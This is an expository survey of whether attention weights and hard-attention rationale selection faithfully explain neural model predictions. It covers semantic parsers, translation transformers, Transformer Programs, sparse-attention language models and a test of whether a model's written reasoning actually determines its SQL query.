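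Changing the attention weights often had little effect on the prediction. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, a few words are decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

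Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had run a separate automatic search for each text, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so a trained attention layer might never produce the weights they found. A yes-or-no classifier reduces an IMDb review, which averages 179 words, to one number, so many different weightings will inevitably give the same result.

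Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They also tested whether various sets of weights would help a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
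|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained to use different weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, the different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

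On three of the four datasets, the LSTM with different weights scored within 0.02 of the original. Its score fell more on the diabetes dataset, although a model with less extreme weights matched the original there. Jain and Wallace's main finding, that a model can reach much the same predictions with very different attention, therefore holds under the stricter test.

The results from the simple network give some support to the other side. The original weights helped it on every dataset, while the alternative weights worked much worse on three of the four. The original weights evidently reflected which words tend to be informative. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the weights faithfully explain the LSTM's predictions, because the LSTM could have obtained the same information through another word's vector.

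Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the single true explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that developers who want to know which words mattered should use saliency methods, such as gradients, which are designed for that purpose.

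*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes produce a word they were told not to use, found a similar gap between attention and behaviour. In the cases where the word was most likely, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model produced the word and 1.2% when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal that does not directly show which information the model uses.

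### Which objections hard attention escapes

Hard attention avoids the problem of low-weighted words affecting the result, because it leaves the vectors of unselected words out of the calculation. But TNSP still has the problem of contextual vectors, as do the LSTM classifiers.

The objection about alternative weights applies in a weaker form. TNSP might predict `InfluentialTeensByYear` from "Teens" as readily as from "Influential". In that case, it still used the vector of "Influential", but this does not show that the word was necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly argue that a soft attention explanation can be valid without being the only one.

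Their equal-weights test also has a counterpart for hard attention, which is to sample every word with the same probability and measure the accuracy. If accuracy hardly fell, the selections would explain very little. Accuracy would probably fall more for TNSP than for a sentiment classifier, because TNSP has to choose among many symbols, and different words are less likely to lead to the same choice by accident. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling attention disrupted predictions more for open-ended questions about news articles than for most of the two-way classification tasks.

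### When the selector and predictor lock each other in

The selected words can mislead readers about the prediction even if the predictor sees only those words. The selector, which Lei and colleagues call the generator, and the predictor learn together, and each adapts to the other's mistakes. Yu and colleagues call the result interlocking.

They imagine a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector happens to start by choosing the second sentence, the predictor learns to use that one and performs badly on the first. Switching to the first sentence would then increase the error, so training doesn't push the selector to switch. The table shows their illustrative losses, where lower is better.

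| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Select sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Select sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Let $\pi$ be the probability of selecting sentence 1. The average loss is $20 - 19\pi$ with the first predictor and $2 + 8\pi$ with the second, and training the predictor leads to whichever is lower:

$$L(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi)$$

The loss is 2 at $\pi = 0$ and 1 at $\pi = 1$, but it rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, so training that lowers the loss in small steps cannot get from the worse sentence to the better one.

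Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss plotted against the selection probabilities is a straight line. Following the lowest line at each point gives a curve that bends downwards at both ends, so training can get stuck at either end. The lower bound that Cheng and colleagues maximise is also linear in the attention weights when the predictor is fixed, so TNSP could settle on a poor word in the same way.

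To see how serious the problem is, Yu and colleagues first deliberately trained the predictor on an unhelpful part of each beer review, the opening sentence, which usually describes the beer's appearance. They then trained the whole system to predict the rating for smell or palate. The comparison includes their own method, A2R (attention-to-rationale). Rationale F1 measures the overlap between the words a system selects and the words that people marked.

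| Rating and length of the bad start | System | Accuracy | Opening sentence selected | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 passes | Lei and colleagues | 82.6% | 14.5% | 61.5 |
| Smell, 10 passes | A2R | 84.5% | 10.4% | 69.2 |
| Smell, 20 passes | Lei and colleagues | 76.8% | 80.5% | 11.0 |
| Smell, 20 passes | A2R | 80.0% | 41.5% | 46.3 |
| Palate, 20 passes | Lei and colleagues | 75.6% | 100.0% | 0.6 |
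| Palate, 20 passes | A2R | 76.7% | 97.0% | 0.6 |

In the worst case, the original design selected the wrong sentence every time but still predicted three quarters of the ratings correctly, presumably because a beer rated highly on one aspect tends to be rated highly on others. A developer would be unlikely to notice the fault from the accuracy alone. The rationales were faithful, since the predictor did use the opening sentence, but that sentence was a poor basis for judging palate.

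A2R adds a second predictor that uses soft attention. Both predictors use the same attention weights, but the soft predictor receives a weighted average of the whole text, while the original predictor receives only the selected words. Training penalises differences between their predictions. The selector learns from the soft predictor, whose loss has a better shape under certain assumptions. After training, A2R discards the soft predictor, so unselected text still cannot affect the final prediction.

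A2R escaped most of the traps, but not the one in the last two rows. Soft attention alone also failed there, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor had become too fixed to learn. With ordinary training, A2R raised rationale F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with almost no change for appearance.

TNSP contains part of this remedy by accident, because it chooses its operations with soft attention, which also trains the scoring parameters. It is unknown whether this is enough to prevent interlocking.

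### Selections that encode the answer

The selector can also make the decision itself and encode it in the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a selector that highlights the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. The predictor could then read the answer from the position of the highlight and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. It is faithful by the usual definition, because the predictor received only the highlighted text, but it doesn't help the user understand the prediction.

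To check whether this could happen in practice, they trained another network to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For IMDb reviews, the guesses were right 69.1% of the time with the system of Lei and colleagues, compared with 50% by chance. For news articles on four topics, they were right 41.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore contain information about the decision, but the predictor may not use it. The positions could be informative for another reason, such as reviewers placing praise and criticism in different parts of a review.

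A subtler failure occurs when a selector bases its decision on one phrase and highlights another. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector might base its decision on "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", having learned in training that this word leads the predictor to the same decision. The highlight would look reasonable but hide the real basis for the decision.

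*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2025 paper that rebuilt the beer experiment, found that a selector can also create a link between words and labels that does not exist in the data. If it mostly selected commas from positive reviews and full stops from negative ones, the predictor would learn to treat commas as a sign of a positive review, even if each mark was as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The paper's remedy is to search for selections that exploit such false links and train the predictor not to respond to them. Replacing the unselected text with zeros, as Dai and Goebel (2026) do, would not be enough on its own, because the false signal is in the selected text. Zeros also leave the positions of the selected words visible.

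The position of the one word TNSP selects can encode little information, since a 14-word question has only 14 positions. But TNSP hardly needs such a code, because the selected vector can carry the information directly. Much as in the example of the review about Iran, the parser could recognise a NASCAR relation from "brickyard 400" and select "venue".

### Training the predictor separately

After the dispute over attention weights, Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter together developed FRESH (faithful rationale extraction from saliency thresholding). They accepted the criticism of attention but still made use of it. They first trained an ordinary classifier on full texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score the words. They then kept only the highest-scoring words or the best continuous passage, and trained a new classifier on these extracts alone.

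The scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the selected text is meant to explain only the second, which receives no other input. The two classifiers also train one after the other, so they cannot trap each other in a poor solution, and the method needs neither REINFORCE nor penalties.

With 30% of the words in full film reviews, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text and 0.87 for Lei and colleagues' design. With 20% of the words in the much shorter SST sentences, the scores were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.74, respectively. FRESH was also more stable. Across five random starts on SST, its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while the older design's ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

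Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected a particular passage or how the second classifier uses that passage. The extracts could also still carry hidden signals. When Jacovi and Goldberg guessed FRESH's decisions from the positions of its extracts, they were right 54.2% of the time on IMDb and 35.4% on the news articles. Both rates were above chance, though closer to it than with the older design.

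A developer could apply the same approach to a parser by training TNSP with soft attention, recording the highest-weighted word for each relation, and training a new predictor on that word without its context. This would stop the leakage through the encoder, but not through the stack. It would probably lower accuracy by more than the one point TNSP lost with hard attention. SCANNER's single words were often too ambiguous for Freebase even with their context, and the SST results show how much accuracy can fall on short texts.

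Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. Their model first makes its prediction from the full text, then selects a passage as evidence and checks that the passage leads to the same prediction. Selecting the passage cannot reduce accuracy because the prediction comes first. The passage shows only that this part of the text would have been enough for the prediction, not how the model reached it.

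### Tracing a parser's uncertainty to words

*Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Dong, Quirk and Lapata, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on what attention misses in semantic parsers. Dong and colleagues wanted to tell users which words made a parser unsure, so that users could rephrase them. Their parser used soft attention and treated both the sentence and the logical form as plain sequences.

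They measured uncertainty by running the parser 30 times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off. A token whose probability varied widely between runs got a high uncertainty score. They then passed this score backwards through the network, from the output to the input words. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its value. For example, a unit with contributions of 0.6 and 0.2 passes three quarters of its score to the first input and one quarter to the second. Because the procedure continues through the LSTM, the score can reach words whose information was carried in another word's vector.

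The alternative was to divide each token's uncertainty among the words according to their attention weights. As a reference for comparing the methods, Dong and colleagues estimated which words caused the uncertainty. They added noise to the vector of one word at a time and measured how much the output varied. The table shows how many of the top two or four words each method shared with this reference. IFTTT contains user-written automation recipes, and DJANGO contains lines of Python code with English descriptions.

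| Method | IFTTT, top 2 | IFTTT, top 4 | DJANGO, top 2 | DJANGO, top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 52.5% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Tracing through the network | 60.8% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 78.8% |

Tracing was better in every comparison, by 5 to 13 points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the information that flows through the LSTMs, which attention weights alone do not reflect. However, the reference is only an approximation, and it may favour tracing because noise added to a word can spread through the network along the same paths that tracing follows. The experiment also concerns the causes of uncertainty, which are not necessarily the words that led the parser to its prediction.

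A developer could adapt the method to hard attention by starting from the score of a predicted relation instead of its uncertainty. Tracing that score through the selected vector and back to the input words would estimate how much of the vector for "venue" came from "brickyard 400".

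## Can single-word selection be built into transformers?

TNSP encodes a question with LSTMs and then attends to it once for each prediction. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no LSTM and moves information between words only through attention. It has several layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position in the text, each head computes its own attention weights and passes on a weighted average.

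The easiest way to combine single-word selection with transformers would be to replace TNSP's LSTMs with a transformer encoder and still sample one word for each relation or entity. But that word's vector would also contain information that dozens of attention heads had collected from the rest of the question, so the selected word would explain the prediction no better than it does with LSTMs.

The alternative is to make every head select a single word, which requires many more selections. The standard transformer for translation has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention layer. Encoding the 14 words of the running example would take 6 × 8 × 14 = 672 selections. Each decoder layer attends to both the input and the earlier output, so every output token would need another 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 selections. TNSP makes four selections for the whole logical form.

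Deng and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2018. They estimated that the best translation models of the time made about 150 attention choices per translated word, and doubted that their training method would work at that scale. TNSP's selections do not affect later steps, but in a transformer, each selection feeds into the next layer. If each of the 48 decoder heads that attend to the input selects one of 14 words, there are $14^{48}$, or about $10^{55}$, possible combinations for a single output token.

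### One word per head in translation

Such a model can still be trained with an approximate gradient. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* to make translation faster. During training, each decoder head samples one position, and the straight-through estimator provides the approximate gradient. During translation, the head picks the position with the highest score, so it can look up one vector instead of computing a softmax and a weighted average.

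Decoding was 1.43 times faster, at 215 sentences per second instead of 150. Translation quality hardly changed. On English to German, the BLEU score was 27.73 with hard attention and 27.55 with soft attention. On English to French, it was 39.39 with hard attention and 39.54 with soft. In tests on 12 further translation directions, none of the differences was statistically significant.

Hard attention lowered TNSP's score by about a point but did not lower the scores of these translation models. One likely reason is that it restricts them much less. Eight heads can select eight different words in each layer, and the next layer can select others.

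The encoder in these experiments kept its soft attention, so the selected vectors were still mixtures of words. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used hard attention in the encoder too, the English-German score fell to 26.60. They suggest that the encoder may need to attend to more words, or that it is more difficult to train because it is further from the output. This loss is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because the encoder is where the words get mixed.

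### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Soft attention comes close to selecting a single word if the network divides the scores by a low temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first word has a weight of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1. How close it comes also depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the highest score and the next. Every other word has a weight of at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$, so in a text of $n$ words the others together have at most $(n-1)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$. For 14 words, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, this bound is about 0.0006.

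Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, extend this reasoning to whole transformers. They start from a transformer in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or equally to several if they tie. They prove that a soft attention transformer with the same parameters can approximate its output, provided that

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \text{ grows in proportion to } \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{n\,x}{\gamma}$$

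where $x$ is the largest number in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The temperature therefore has to be somewhat lower than the gap. In published constructions the gap often shrinks as the text gets longer. If it shrinks as $1/n$, a text ten times as long needs a temperature more than ten times lower. Small errors also grow from layer to layer, so the constant in the formula increases exponentially with the number of layers.

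Yang and colleagues imitate heads that must choose exactly one position by adding a small, position-dependent bonus to the scores to break ties. They show that this works for every such transformer in a standard class, with either a falling temperature or position vectors that grow with the length of the text.

These results concern expressive power, meaning which functions a transformer can compute with suitable parameters. They do not show that training finds those parameters, and the translation experiment suggests that it often doesn't. When Xu, Liu and colleagues forced an ordinary trained model to use only the top position in each decoder head, its score fell by about 1.2 BLEU points. Even a perfect imitation of hard attention would select among the same mixed vectors, so it would be no easier to understand than the original.

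Theorists study hard attention partly because good techniques exist for proving what hard-attention models cannot do, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). The paper also cites evidence that language models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions, which makes hard attention a reasonable simplification of these models.

### Transformer Programs

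To make the selections readable, a designer has to control both what the vectors contain and which positions the attention heads select. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts both so that the trained network can be converted into Python code. It builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

The first restriction is that the vector at each position holds a list of named variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. The list starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head then writes its output into its own new variable, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the output of every head to the same vector, where the contributions overlap.

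A head then works in three steps:

1. It reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. Training decides which.
2. It looks up the query in a table that gives one matching key for each possible query.
3. It finds the nearest position with that key and copies the value from there. If no position matches, it copies from the first position in the text.

One of their examples is a task in which letters and digits alternate, and the model has to recall which digit followed a letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The trained program uses two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, so the position of "1" now also holds "a". At the final "a", the second head searches for a position where the first head wrote "a", finds the "1" and copies it. The program was right on every test example.

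This design avoids the problem that made TNSP's selected words hard to interpret, which was that their contextual vectors also carried information from other words. A variable with eight possible values can carry at most three bits, and a reader can trace in the code where its value came from.

Other parts of the network have similar limits. Some heads count matching positions instead of copying from one, and the feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs. For tasks with a large vocabulary, several variables together represent each word.

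All these choices are discrete, so training uses Gumbel-softmax and lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for each choice and translate the result into Python. The code is faithful because it computes exactly what the final discrete network computes, but a person may not be able to follow it.

### Accuracy on small and larger tasks

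Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with short inputs, such as sorting up to eight symbols, and scored each output symbol separately. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the tests, added two addition tasks, and also measured how often the whole answer was right.

| Task | Friedman and colleagues, per symbol | Lee and colleagues, per symbol | Lee and colleagues, whole answer |
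|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Sort the input | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count symbols with equal counts | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12% | 2.73% |
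| Add two numbers, with position hints | – | 91.52% | 39.66% |

The last column is the relevant one for semantic parsing, where a single wrong token usually makes the logical form useless.

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the original tasks, except the ones based on counting. The gap widened when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, exceeding 50 points in the hardest case.

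On natural language the comparison was closer. The Transformer Program reached an F1 of 76.1 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. On four text classification tasks, it scored 0.7 points higher than the standard transformer on two, and 0.9 and 3.0 points lower on the others. The standard transformers in these tests were small and started from ready-made word vectors, so the results do not show that the method can compete with a pretrained language model. On three of the four classification tasks, a simple classifier that ignores word order came within about a point of the Transformer Program.

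Much of the difficulty lies in training and, as in TNSP, selection is the hard part to learn. A two-layer program with one head per layer can reverse a sequence of any length, but training from random starting values reached only about 24% accuracy on inputs of up to 16 symbols. Friedman and colleagues then set the heads' variables, their matching tables and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they gave the second head's matching table random starting values but kept the other settings, accuracy was between 18.5% and 40.3%.

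Moving from soft to hard choices also lowers accuracy. In one addition experiment by Lee and colleagues, the soft model answered 90.50% of problems correctly partway through training, but the program extracted from it then answered only 14.16% correctly. After further training at lower temperatures, the extracted program's final accuracy was 56.12%.

### Reading the programs

The code can reveal errors that a test set misses. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs was right on every test example but output 6 when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly. It could not output 7 because no training example had required that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five newly trained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

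Longer programs are harder to understand. The ones for frequency ranking have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes, in which a correct count pushed the final score towards a wrong answer, but could not work out the overall method. Friedman and colleagues had similar doubts and suggested treating the programs for complex tasks as a collection of readable features instead of one readable algorithm. In the name-finding program, for example, a preposition such as "at" before a word makes the location label more likely.

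Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for shorter programs. Each head in their Discrete Transformer copies one number from one position, and small separate networks do the arithmetic. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "take the previous number", and search for a formula that fits each small network. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1, the simplified result was

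$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}$$

which is exactly right. The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Two of the others came close, but division by three reached only 67% and a physics task with a magnetic field 2%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up expressive power for readability. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

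Hard attention may not be necessary for a readable program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from small transformers with ordinary soft attention. The researchers rewrite the network as an equivalent but enormous program, remove every part that has little effect on the output, and replace what remains with simple operations where possible. They accept the result if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. This method often produced short programs for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed for models that did not. Readability seems to depend partly on whether the network has learned a simple rule.

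### Sparse attention in language models

All of these programs solve small tasks. For larger models, researchers have tried to remove most of the attention instead of reducing it to one word per head. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a switch to every connection between two positions in every head of a trained language model. Each switch is a separate yes-or-no decision, as in binomial hard attention, but its score comes from comparing the query at one position with the key at the other. The head multiplies each softmax weight by its switch, so a connection that is switched off passes on nothing. If all the switches are off, the head adds nothing to the vector, so the empty selection that was a problem for TNSP does no harm.

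Further training minimises the expected number of open connections while keeping the prediction error below a set limit. In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, only 0.22% of the connections stayed open with a target error of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, with seven billion parameters, 0.44% stayed open with a target of 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally. These targets correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%.

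Draye and colleagues point out that having each head select a fixed number of positions, even one, would not work as well. Most heads in the sparse GPT-2 attend to nothing at most positions. The model has 144 heads, so selecting one word per head would give each position 144 connections. The sparse model has between 10 and 20 per position, by a rough calculation from the published percentage.

That is still far from a single word, but it makes the model easier to analyse. In a task where GPT-2 must copy a letter from earlier in the text, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues warn against treating such circuits as complete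 explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes having to fine-tune an already trained language model as the main drawback.

Sparse attention shows where information travels, but not what the feed-forward layers do with it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, keeping attention soft but allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activates each one and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same language-modelling error.

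### How current systems write database queries

Semantic parsing itself has mostly moved to large language models. A developer gives the model the question and the database schema, which lists the tables and columns, and the model writes a query, usually in SQL. For the running example, it might write:

```
SELECT c.child
FROM children c JOIN influential_teens t ON c.child = t.person
WHERE c.parent = 'Barack Obama' AND c.sex = 'female' AND t.year = 2014
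```

The model uses ordinary attention, and no step forces it to select a single word. Users can check the result in other ways. For example, someone who knows a little SQL can read the query and see whether it matches their question, regardless of which words led to it.

Some systems also link words in the question to parts of the schema before writing the query. They might link "Most Influential Teens" to the table `influential_teens` and "daughter" to both `child` and `sex`. Unlike a single sampled word, a link can cover a whole phrase. If the system then removes all unlinked columns from the schema, the model writes its query without them. This is similar to the guarantee that hard attention gives, but for columns instead of words. The model still reads the whole question, so the links do not prove which word led it to use a column.

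A language model can also write out its reasoning, such as first finding Obama's daughters and then keeping those on the 2014 list. This reasoning explains why the query combines two conditions, whereas TNSP gives no selected word for `and`. It is also much easier for a non-expert to read than a list of words and relations.

But the model could write sensible steps and still produce the query some other way. A developer can test for this by changing "2014" to "2013" in the reasoning but not in the question, then letting the model continue. If the query still contains 2014, the model did not take the year from its written reasoning. TNSP's design guarantees only that a prediction does not use the vectors of the unselected words, and no such test is needed to establish this.
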